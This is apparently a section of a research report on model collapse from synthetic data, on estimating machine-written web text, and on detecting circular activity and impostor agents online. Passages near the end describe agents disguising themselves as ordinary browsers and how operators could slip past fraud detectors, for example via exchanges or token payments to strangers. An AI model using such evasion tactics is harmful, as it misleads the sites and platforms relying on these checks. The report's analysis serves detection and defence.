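Strong collapse and the π²/6 bound are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error does not grow without limit over many rounds if the old data stay in the training set, while Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it does not keep falling as the data grow if the synthetic share stays the same. An error that levels off at a fixed value satisfies both results. In the accumulation table, for example, the thousandth model is no better than the first despite all its extra data.

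| Work | What grows | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Number of rounds | Size of an almost wholly synthetic training set | Variety shrinks, error rises |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Rounds and data | Original data remain in the set | Error has an upper limit |
| Kazdan and colleagues, fixed budget | Rounds and pool of data | Size of the sample each model learns from | Error rises, then usually levels off |
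| Dohmatob and colleagues | Data | Synthetic share and quality | Error has a lower limit |

The evidence for strong collapse in language models is weaker than the proof for regression. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, of which 0.1% to 100% were synthetic. Moderate shares of synthetic data slowed the improvement that came with more data. The team expected this improvement to stop eventually but did not report seeing it stop. Among models trained only on synthetic stories, larger ones did better up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond 30 billion, so using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem.

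They also tried relabelling the synthetic examples with each new model's predictions. In regression, this restored the normal benefit of more data, but the result was always worse than training on the real data alone. The method also requires knowing which examples are real.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers on the subject and finds eight definitions, several of which conflict.

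Three of the definitions concern the average error on real data. Depending on the paper, collapse means that this error rises sharply, rises at all, or grows without limit. Another four concern what the model produces: its output loses all variety, distinct groups in the data merge or disappear, rare cases disappear, or the model starts to produce things unlike any real data. The last definition, which Dohmatob and colleagues studied, is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

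Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a mixture that included its own output, and the generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

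The *Nature* paper also uses "collapse" in more than one sense. It defines early collapse as the loss of rare cases and late collapse as convergence to something unlike the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that its theorem about bell curves also includes a third kind, in which error grows without limit because the mean wanders, not because variance is lost. In the language-model experiment, they read the error as levelling off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's. In their view, this result is collapse in the sense of text unlike the real data, and also under the strictest definition, which counts any rise in error. It is not collapse in the sense of unlimited error, merged groups or lost rare cases.

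*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) returns to the list of eight. Xie and Hu's review describes collapse as generally irreversible and recovery as nearly impossible. That is true if developers have only the model's own output to train on, but those who kept the original data can go back to it.

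Giving more weight to studies with realistic assumptions, Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast that average error will not rise catastrophically or without limit, because developers keep old data, collect more, and filter it better each year. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, though they cannot say how many or how fast. They think the benefit of additional data may change too.

The first part of this forecast is well supported, but its sources are not independent. Schaeffer co-wrote the papers by Gerstgrasser and by Kazdan, as did both researchers who wrote the paper extending the π²/6 bound. Shared authorship does not weaken a proof, but it matters for the judgement about which assumptions are realistic, since this group had already argued for accumulation.

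One of Schaeffer and colleagues' arguments also offers limited reassurance because it covers only total collapse, which is the last stage. In the model of the weather reports, the time until a single outcome is left grows with the size of the dataset. They calculate that with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But hail can disappear in the first round. An obscure fact that appears on three web pages is similarly easy to lose, no matter how many other pages there are.

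### Why checking changes the result

All of these experiments used the models' output unfiltered. In practice, developers often keep only the synthetic examples that pass a check, such as a program that runs the code or a person who reads the summary. A check can add information that the model did not have, which violates the assumption that no outside information enters the loop.

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers but also 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 54 correct and 8 wrong ones pass, so the accepted set is 87% correct. If the next model also answers 87% of the problems correctly and its answers go through the same check, the next accepted set is 97% correct. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 90/20, or 4.5, just as an honest recommendation raised the odds that Brolly was accurate.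 A checker that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng et al. (2025) trained models on two tasks, calculating the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news. Models trained on unchecked model output collapsed on both. Selecting the output with a checker prevented the collapse, even when the checker made mistakes.

The example above assumes that the checker's mistakes are spread evenly, but they may not be. If it accepts one kind of wrong answer 95% of the time, that error will become more common relative to correct answers in every round. This is a Goodhart effect in training. It is least likely when the check is nearly perfect, as with the small programs that verify formal proofs. It is more likely when the checker is another language model, because such judges share a bias toward machine-written text.

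Checking for correctness also doesn't restore variety. If a model has stopped producing an unusual but valid method of proof, the checker has no examples of it to accept.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, designed a filter that selects samples by whether they move the model's estimate back towards the true value, rather than by whether each sample is correct. Without a filter, estimates trained on purely synthetic data stay near the true value only if the size of each generation's dataset grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. With the filter, a smaller dataset is enough, but training the filter requires a set of samples that someone has already labelled as good. The method has worked on simple distributions, which are very different from web text.

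Checking makes economic sense because judging an example is usually easier than writing one. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* describes how Stanford researchers trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and got comparable performance for under $600. This shows that one model's output can be very useful for training another, but it doesn't test for collapse. The examples came from a stronger model and the researchers did only one round of training, so errors had no chance to build up.

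### Many models sharing one pool of data

Most experiments follow a single line of models, each trained on the output of the last. On the web, the output of many companies' models mixes together, and models later train on the mixture. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) describes this as an epidemic with two populations, data collections and models. Infection spreads from contaminated models to collections, and from contaminated collections to the models trained on them. Collections recover through filtering, and models recover through retraining on clean data.

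As with a disease, the outcome depends on a reproduction number, R₀. Contamination persists if it is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Wang's model,

R₀ = √( b₁b₂ / ((g₁ + m₁)(g₂ + m₂)) )

where b₁ and b₂ are the monthly rates at which collections and models become infected, g₁ and g₂ the rates at which they recover, and m₁ and m₂ the rates at which they go out of use. Wang's baseline values are 0.216 and 0.34 for infection, 0.099 and 0.06 for recovery, and 0.02 and 0.03 for going out of use, which gives an R₀ of 2.62. An optimistic set of values gives 1.10 and a pessimistic one 6.63.

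Wang says these numbers are not measurements. The recovery rate for data, for example, is a guess at how much machine text detectors catch (85%) multiplied by a guess at how many platforms use them (12%). The product is a share of the text, and nothing in the calculation makes it a monthly rate. Wang then estimated the baseline infection rate by adding the observed growth of machine text to the assumed rates of recovery and disuse, which guarantees that data in the baseline is infected faster than it is removed.

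A more basic problem is that the equations assume only contaminated models infect data. Even a model trained only on human writing produces synthetic text. If R₀ fell below 1, the equations would predict that contamination dies out, while clean models would keep adding synthetic text to the web. The formula is a reasonable way to think about how filtering and retraining interact, but it is not enough to determine whether the web has passed a threshold.

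Wang's experiments are more useful than the formula. Wang trained GPT-2 on 2,000 passages from Wikipedia, then ran seven more rounds, training each new model on a mixture of fresh real passages and the previous model's output. The table shows how much perplexity rose compared with a chain of models trained only on real passages, where it stayed at about 33.5.

| Synthetic share | Rise after one round | Rise after seven rounds |
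|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 3.68 | 5.08 |
| 100% | 15.49 | 93.45 |

When each round included some real text, more than 70% of the damage happened in the first round and the rest built up slowly. Without any real text, the damage kept growing, and the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell from 0.68 to 0.38. A smaller test on Shakespeare showed the same pattern.

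Wang also tested whether using synthetic text from several models helps. With purely synthetic data, using five models instead of one reduced the final rise from 87.6 to 85.6, a difference that could be due to chance. When half the data was synthetic, the rises were 2.18 and 2.20, effectively the same. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* reaches the opposite conclusion.

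The two results may not conflict. Wang's models were all copies of GPT-2 with the same starting point, so their errors were probably highly correlated, and five such sources are little better than one. Models from different companies might do better, although the nine judges described at the start of this report came from seven developers and were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Wang's advice to reduce the synthetic share first is sensible either way, because cutting it from 100% to 75% prevented far more damage than adding four models did.

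### What the models of 2026 do and do not show

The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2023, even though their developers had to collect recent text from a web that already contained a lot of machine writing. This is good evidence against the most dramatic forecast, that ordinary contamination would soon make new models useless. It is also what we would expect from the accumulation results, because developers still have the older human text and select what they add.

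The improvement in newer models is not evidence that synthetic data do no harm. Developers also increased computing power, improved their training methods and deliberately used checked synthetic data, and any of these could hide a loss from unchecked text. An error floor of the kind in *Strong Model Collapse* would make a new model less good than it could have been, but not worse than the last one, so comparing the two would not reveal the loss.

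Average scores are also a poor test for the kind of collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues consider most likely. If a model lost half of the facts that appear on only a few web pages, its score on a test of common knowledge might not change. Bland or repetitive output doesn't prove that a model has collapsed either, since it can also result from text-generation settings that favor likely words or from later training to please users.

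The experiments in this section used small models, most with 9 million to a few billion parameters, and none tested a leading model of 2026. A direct test would train two large models in the same way, one on text from before chatbots became common and the other on the same amount of recent text. Researchers could then compare how well the two recall obscure facts and how varied their writing is. The comparison would need care because recent text also covers different topics than older text.

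## How much machine-written text enters training data, and whether it can be filtered out

The harm that machine-written text does to later models depends on how much of it enters their training data. Developers seldom publish that data, so outside researchers measure the web instead. Most use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that saves billions of public pages about once a month and supplies text for many language models.

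### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found such text on only 10% of English pages in July 2026.

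Other studies count only new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the oldest copy of each page saved in the Internet Archive. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers articles with publication dates, and Law's 2025 study, *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, covers pages newly found by the analytics company Ahrefs.

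| Work | Pages | Detector | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | Any page with AI-written or AI-edited text | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new, July 2026 | Open Pangram | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after November 2022 | Open Pangram | The same | 35% |
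| Dolezal and colleagues | English, new, first half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | AI-written or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles, new, early 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | Mostly AI-written | 50% |
| Law | English, new, April 2025, one per site | Ahrefs' own | Any AI text | 74% |

The two studies of old and new pages disagree more than the table suggests. For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, over three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found with the same detector and archive. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text that the detector misses. The same adjustment would raise Bestvater and colleagues' 10% to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, leaving them out would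 raise the 13% only to about 22%. Different detector thresholds may explain some of the rest.

Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9% to 24.4%, which is probably too narrow. In their fitted model, the Binoculars detector did little better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram and on how often that detector misses AI text in test collections. The method also found AI text on 0.8% to 4.9% of pages in 2019, depending on how well linked the site was, although the true share that year was close to zero.

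Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' work, notes that its 35% figure for recent pages matches the Internet Archive result. Both detectors come from Pangram Labs and may share errors, which weakens the support this match provides. The figures are also about a year apart, and only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples carried a publication date.

The trends are hard to reconcile too. Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. If all new pages followed that pattern, the share among old and new pages together would rise more and more slowly. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up instead, from 4.6 percentage points a year up to January 2025 to 8.1 since. The extra growth may come from pages that are not articles, such as those of shops and local businesses. About four-fifths of the increase since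 late 2021 was on sites that few important sites link to.

AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, which fewer people are likely to see, and on 11.6% of pages on the most-linked ones. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports a separate Graphite analysis in which people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in search results, though these figures don't measure how many people read the pages.

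### Why 74% of new pages is not 74% of training data

Law's figure includes every page with any text that looks machine-written. Only 2.5% of the pages were entirely AI-written, and 71.7% were mixed. Law sorted many of the mixed pages into bands by their share of AI text, such as 11% to 40%. If each page's share is taken as the middle of its band and all pages are assumed to be the same length, AI text makes up between a quarter and a third of the total. The estimate is a range because it is unclear whether the breakdown covers the mixed pages or all pages.

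The sample also had one page per site, so a hairdresser's site counted as much as a national newspaper's. In Visokay and colleagues' data, the two least-linked groups make up 99% of sites but 70.5% of pages, and they have the most AI text. Sampling by site therefore raises the figure. Law gives no error rate for the detector.

New pages are also a small part of what developers can use. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages collected over 18 years and adds 3 to 5 billion each month. At 4 billion a month, a year of new pages would be about 14% of the enlarged archive. If 74% of those pages had some AI text, they would make up about 10% of the archive. Developers then remove duplicates and low-quality pages, give some sources extra weight, and add books and code, so the share of these pages in training data may differ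 from their share of the archive.

Wang nevertheless cites the 74% figure in research on model collapse and uses its source to help set the baseline infection rate in the epidemic model.

### Detectors that judge one text

A developer who wants to remove machine text can run a detector on each page. Some detectors, such as Pangram's, are trained on labelled examples. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to language models. Visokay and colleagues tested both kinds, treating web pages from before 2022 as human-written. Pangram 4 is a newer commercial detector, and two of its figures below are calculated from their results.

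| Text | Open Pangram | Binoculars | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human web pages in English, wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 3.0% | Under 0.1% |
| Human web pages in English and another language, wrongly flagged | 28.5% | 2.8% | Under 0.1% |
| AI-written English text, caught | 72% | 73% | 87% |
| English essays co-written with AI, caught | 94% | 34% | 93% |
| AI-written text in other languages, caught | 36% | 15% | 71% |

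Vendors and users often report better results. Graphite found that the three detectors it used missed less than 2% of AI articles on average, but it had generated all the articles with one set of prompts and nobody had edited them. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram v3 made no errors on texts over 50 words, but they tested only 20 AI and 20 human texts in each length group. A detector that misses 14% of AI texts would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

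It is also unclear how much of an edited text AI must have written for the text to count as machine-written. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of essays in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the essays in which AI had written more than three-quarters of the text.

Some detectors have been more likely to mistake human writing for AI text when the writer was using a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-proficiency essays by Chinese writers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Learners tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their writing more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the Chinese writers' essays, the false positive rate fell to about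 12%. Newer detectors may do better, but the table can't show this because it gives error rates by the language of the page, not the writer's first language.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 328 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text. If a developer removed every page that Open Pangram flags, the filter would catch 236 of them and also remove 30 human-written pages, leaving AI text on 13% of the remaining pages. Among 1,000 pages in other languages, 170 contain AI text and the filter would catch about 62, lowering the share only from 17% to 12%. It would also remove more than a quarter of the human-written pages that combine English with another language.

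### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a developer has a model put into its text. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each new token. The model favours green tokens, and anyone with the key can count them. If the lists are equally long, the score for a text of T tokens is

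z = (green tokens − T/2) / (√T / 2)

Ordinary text of 200 tokens has about 100 green tokens, the ones a watermark favors. A text with 140 has a z-score of 5.7, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. If someone rewrites the text so that only half of the extra green tokens survive, it has about 120 and a z-score of 2.8, which would happen by chance about once in 400 texts. A filter strict enough to catch the rewritten text would therefore also remove millions of human-written pages from a billion.

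Watermarks can help filter machine-written text out of training data only if the model's developer uses them and shares a way to check for them, and people can run open-weight models without a watermark.

### Estimating a share without labelling any text

Someone who only needs to know how much of a collection is machine-written does not have to decide which texts are. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts and 11% of AI texts, and in 3% of the collection. Then

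AI share = (rate in collection − rate in human text) / (rate in AI text − rate in human text)

which is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. Liang and colleagues developed a method in 2024 that uses many words at once and finds the share that best fits all of their frequencies. They later applied it to scientific papers and estimated that language models had modified up to about 22% of the text in computer-science abstracts by September 2024.

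The same formula corrects a detector's count. If Open Pangram flags 20% of a set of English pages, the estimated share of machine-written pages is (20 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a version with separate false positive rates for different kinds of pages.

Methods that estimate the share of AI text from word frequencies fail if the rate at which humans or AI models use those words changes. Bestvater and colleagues tracked a list of words that AI models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The words appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in early 2024 and 26.0 times in early 2026, although the share of .com pages that a detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. An estimate based on these words alone would have missed that growth, possibly because newer models use them less. Em dash use doubled over the same period, but some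 of the increase could come from people copying the style.

### SynthSentry's test of a whole corpus

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose checking a whole collection of text, or *corpus*, before training on it.

1. The program measures each document's variety of vocabulary, how quickly its rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable it is. Models tend to disagree less about generated text.
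2. It averages each measure over the corpus, leaving out extreme documents.
3. It compares these averages, f, with the averages μ for text from before generative AI. The score is √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)), where Σ records how much the measures normally vary and how they move together.
4. It flags the corpus if the score is higher than that of, say, 95% of clean samples.

The evidence so far is very limited. In one test, Myakala and colleagues made 36 small corpora by mixing hand-written sentences with repetitive templates. Their combined score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the synthetic share of each corpus, but variety of vocabulary alone reached 0.97. The combined score may do better on fluent AI text, which has a wider vocabulary than the templates.

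When the team set the program's flagging threshold using the same 15 documents that defined clean text, the program wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples instead of the intended 5%. Using 100 separate documents to set the threshold brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in every field. However, most of this "human" text also came from templates.

The team has not yet tested text from several generations of models or compared the program with existing detectors. Removing the highest-scoring parts of a corpus did not improve a model trained on the rest, because the synthetic text had not reduced performance. Removing 75% of the corpus deleted facts that the model needed. The score also does not distinguish an unusually rich vocabulary from a poor one, so either could make a corpus look equally suspicious. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a corpus,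 but it does not estimate how much of the text is synthetic.

### Small languages

Machine text can make up a much larger share of the text in a language with few writers online. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that had a matching translation elsewhere on the web. About 57% belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages, and the quality of these sets suggested that machines had produced many of them. The collection left out every sentence without a translation, so the figure is not a share of the whole web, though people have misquoted it that way. More importantly, they found that such translations make up a large part of all web text in some smaller languages.

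Wikipedia is often one of the main sources of text in these languages. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has over six million articles, nearly all written by one bot that filled in templates from databases. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's own check of the Inuktitut edition found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences.

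A translation program trained on machine-translated Wikipedia pages learns earlier programs' mistakes, and its users may then add more of them to Wikipedia. Smaller-language editions have few fluent editors to correct these mistakes. On English Wikipedia, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found that detectors with a false positive rate of about 1% flagged just over 5% of new articles in August 2024.

Visokay and colleagues' lower figure for pages without English, 17%, is weak evidence about small languages, because more than half of those pages were in languages that none of their test collections covered.

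### Machine answers in data bought as human

Developers and researchers also pay people for labels, text and opinions, partly to get data that no model produced. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke data and a classifier trained for the task to estimate that 33% to 46% of the summaries involved a language model. In a follow-up that October, about 30% of workers used a model when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one, and blocking copy and paste to make it harder, cut this by about half.

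Summaries are easy to hand to a chatbot, so these rates may not hold for other work. But when a worker asks a chatbot for a yes-or-no label, there is no wording for a detector to examine. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants from the research platform Prolific said they had used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions.

Bots can also complete surveys without a person. Westwood built one that kept a consistent invented identity and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents, according to a paper published in November 2025. Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete, while a typical payment was $1.50. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 bot responses would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The experiment did not measure how many bots are already taking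 surveys.

Research on AI text depends on the same pools of workers. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 annotators from Prolific judge whether claims were true, and found no significant link between the amount of AI text on the web and the rate of factual errors. If some annotators asked a chatbot whether a claim was true, the study was partly checking one model's output against another's.

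## Detecting and preventing circular activity when honest users are also machines

Most detectors of circular activity in trades, reviews or web traffic look for one of four signs. *Automation* is behaviour that people rarely show, such as steady activity all night. *Similarity* means that supposedly separate accounts share wording, timing, payment sizes or a source of funds. A *closed group* is a set of accounts that deal mainly with one another. *Missing economic substance* means that no money, goods or information reaches anyone outside the group.

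| Sign | Honest agents that also show it | How an operator can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Nearly all of them | Imitate people's timing and mouse movements |
| Similarity | Agents that share a model, a checklist or a wallet provider | Vary the wording, amounts and funders |
| Closed group | Agents in a small specialist field | Deal with outsiders too |
| Missing substance | Agents whose payments are one company's internal bookkeeping | Let some money leave, or send it through an exchange |

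### Why automation and similarity are now weaker evidence

When nearly all honest customers were people, a shop that detected a program had usually found a fake customer. Programs are still fairly easy to recognise. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Some of the agents had identical browsers, but their typing, scrolling and mouse movements identified them. Some pasted text instead of typing it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse there. A classifier trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, detected only one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that Browser Use, an open-source agent, broke the usual rules for a set of browser labels in 89% of its requests.

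However, identifying a visitor as a program does not show whether its purpose is honest. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent moving quickly through a shop to the checkout could be a customer's assistant or part of a fraud, and that the two behave the same way. HUMAN sells bot detection, so it has little reason to understate what behaviour can reveal.

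Some older detection rules now fail, including the common practice of suspecting wallets that are used once and abandoned. In Ling and colleagues' data on x402, a payment protocol for programs, 73% of all paying wallets were active on only one day, compared with about 2% of the wallets behind fictitious or internal payments. A rule against short-lived wallets would have missed nearly all of the wallets behind those payments.

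Very regular timing is still evidence of circular activity, but it is weak because an honest agent may also run on a schedule. Agents make payments at uneven intervals when they buy in response to somebody's needs, while a script that serves no demand can keep to an exact schedule.

Closed groups and missing substance remain more reliable signals because a customer who wants something has to get it from somebody else, so the money ends up with a seller the customer doesn't control. The value-closure test for agent payments relies on this.

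The shape of a payment network is not enough to establish circular activity. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments flowed almost entirely one way, from many payers to a few hubs that shared hardly any payers. They note that an ordinary company that bills by use would look much the same. Better evidence is a hub that sends its revenue back to whoever funded the payers.

An operator can still hide such a loop. Ling and colleagues did not trace money through exchanges, because doing so could link strangers. If an operator funded its payers from one exchange account and paid the hub's takings into another, the payments would probably count as unattributed. The operator would have to pay exchange fees and, at many exchanges, pass an identity check.

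### The base-rate problem

Suppose a test catches 95% of false activity and wrongly flags 5% of honest activity. If 500 of 10,000 payments are false, it flags 475 of them and 475 of the 9,500 honest ones, so half of its flags are right. If 6,000 of the payments are false, it flags 5,700 of them and 200 of the 4,000 honest ones, so about 97% of its flags are right.

In general, if p is the share of activity that is false, c the share of false activity that the test catches, and w the share of honest activity that it wrongly flags, then

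share of flags that are right = cp / (cp + w(1 − p))

The table also includes the case where w rises to 50%, as it might for a test of automation once about half of honest customers send agents.

| Share of activity that is false | Flags that are right, w = 5% | Flags that are right, w = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% | 32% |
| 60% | 97% | 74% |

The share of false activity can change quickly. The share of weekly Polymarket volume that Sirolly and colleagues flagged fell from nearly 60% to less than 5% in five months. If the true share had fallen from 60% to 5%, the share of correct flags from the test in this example would have fallen from 97% to 50%, even with no change to the test.

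How a platform should use a flag therefore depends on the base rate of circular activity. If half of the flags are wrong, the platform should not close accounts because of them, but it can still estimate the total amount of circular activity by correcting for the test's error rates, as researchers do for machine-written web pages.

### Missing ground truth and published rules

These calculations need c and w, which nobody can measure without ground truth. If 5% of activity is false and the test catches 95% of it, 83% of the flags are right when w is 1% but only 33% when w is 10%. A researcher who knows only that w lies somewhere between those values cannot say whether most of the flags are right.

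Researchers can sometimes test a detector by planting known cases. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) studied websites that show AI agents different pages from the ones people see. Their program found 97% of the differences they had planted on test sites. To measure false alarms, they added an extra visit from an ordinary browser, which the program flagged less than 1% of the time.

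This approach is harder to apply to markets. An exchange could plant wash trades, but it would learn only how well a test catches that kind of wash trade. It cannot create a group of traders that it knows to be honest and typical.

Publishing a detector's rules lets outsiders check them, but it also shows operators what to avoid. For example, an operator with a closed cluster of wallets could escape Ling and colleagues' "fictitious" label by paying one cent to a stranger. A secret filter like Artemis's avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot check it. Publication does the least harm when a rule is expensive to evade even for somebody who knows it. Rewording a review to evade a rule costs an operator almost nothing, but if it must send a large share of its money to outsiders, it loses that money.

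### Proof of personhood

Platforms can also try to limit how many identities one party controls. *Proof of personhood* is evidence that a distinct human stands behind an account. Ideally, it doesn't reveal who that person is. The company World scans people's irises for this purpose and reports that it has verified about 18 million people. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the digital identity documents that EU countries must offer in a phone wallet by the end of 2026.

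1. A person's wallet proves to a company or agency, the *issuer*, that it holds a valid document, without disclosing a name or any other detail.
2. The issuer signs a fixed number of digital tokens, k, without being able to see them. The tokens expire after a set period.
3. The person's browser gives one token to each website at the start of a visit.
4. The website checks the issuer's signature and rejects any token that somebody has already used there.

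The issuer and the website cannot match a token to a person even if they share their records, although request timing or a network address may give clues. A person can give tokens to an agent, so the scheme does not separate people from programs. It does limit a person and all their agents to appearing as at most k visitors in total on a site that accepts tokens from only one issuer.

Whether renting tokens is profitable depends on k. Porcelli cites research on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median of $25. Suppose Brolly's owner could rent one person's tokens for that price. With k at 1, each recommendation would cost $25, far more than the 50 cents it brings in. With k at 50, the cost would fall to 50 cents and the owner would break even. In Porcelli's current design, every visit uses up a token, so issuers would have to set k well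 above 1.

A person can also get around the limit because today's wallets identify them to the issuer by a pseudonym, which they can delete and replace to get another k tokens. An earlier system, Idena, verified people by having them all take a test at the same time. Many then gave others control of their accounts for money, and by May 2022, 23 parties controlled at least about 40% of the accounts.

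Such schemes also shut out people without the right document or a suitable phone. A government could stop somebody from getting new tokens by revoking their document. If it ran the issuer, it would also know who had tokens, though not which sites they visited.

Proof of personhood cannot establish that two agents are independent participants. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that agents have no body to scan and that copying one costs almost nothing. It suggests having operators vouch for their agents or put down deposits for them.

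### Signed agents and impostors

Many agents identify themselves to websites by name, but the name is a line of text that anyone can copy. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from the security company Cequence. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords. There were about 50% more of these visits than genuine agent visits counted by Cequence across five industries that week.

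In the other case, a real agent posed as an ordinary desktop browser on a telecom company's website, where it signed in, reviewed bills and added devices to shopping carts. A browser update exposed it, because customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while almost all of this traffic switched in 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its browsers. Cequence had found that the visits were automated and similar to one another, but it judged them harmless, and they continued.

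Cequence sells protection against bots, and two cases are too few to show how common impersonation is. Other estimates vary widely. In *81.8% of My “AI Assistant” Traffic Was Fake*, Forrester checked 33 visits made to a new website under the names of AI assistants. Only six came from addresses the assistants' developers had published. HUMAN Security found that 5.7% of the requests its customers received in the name of AI crawlers were fake. Forrester's site had hardly any genuine visitors, so automated scanners probably made up an unusually large share of its traffic.

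Cryptographic signatures make impersonation much harder. Under a standard in development called Web Bot Auth, an operator signs each request with a secret key and the website checks the signature against a public key. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and addresses that a website could check, and six used names that looked like Chrome's.

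Agents have a reason to hide what they are, because many sites turn away those that identify themselves. Chen and colleagues visited 10,000 popular websites with two browsers that differed only in the name they gave, and 21% of the sites refused the one that called itself ChatGPT-User. Agents that can prove their identity get more access. A genuine fetcher for Anthropic's Claude, working from a published address, received 77% of the pages that had been denied to an imitation. But Chen and colleagues attribute most refusals to a few intermediaries, and a small developer may find it hard to get on the lists of trusted agents.

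Privacy is another concern. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that an agent should have the same access as the person it works for. Agents would declare whom they represent, at what scale and for what purpose, but would not have to prove their full identity. However, an impostor can make the same declaration.

A signature also proves only who sent a request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that a simple script can use an agent's signed identity. It proposes asking each client a question about a short story, which a language model can answer but a simple script cannot. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using 1,647 tokens on average. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this costs about a sixth of a cent, which would deter a spammer with a simple script but not an operator who already uses a language model. The method also fails if the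 script's author works out the templates behind the stories.

### Fees, deposits and rate limits

A fee makes each unit of activity more expensive to produce, and charging it doesn't require judging who is honest. Often the first step is to remove a subsidy. Ling and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the network fees that companies paid on behalf of x402 users covered traffic from a few large operators.

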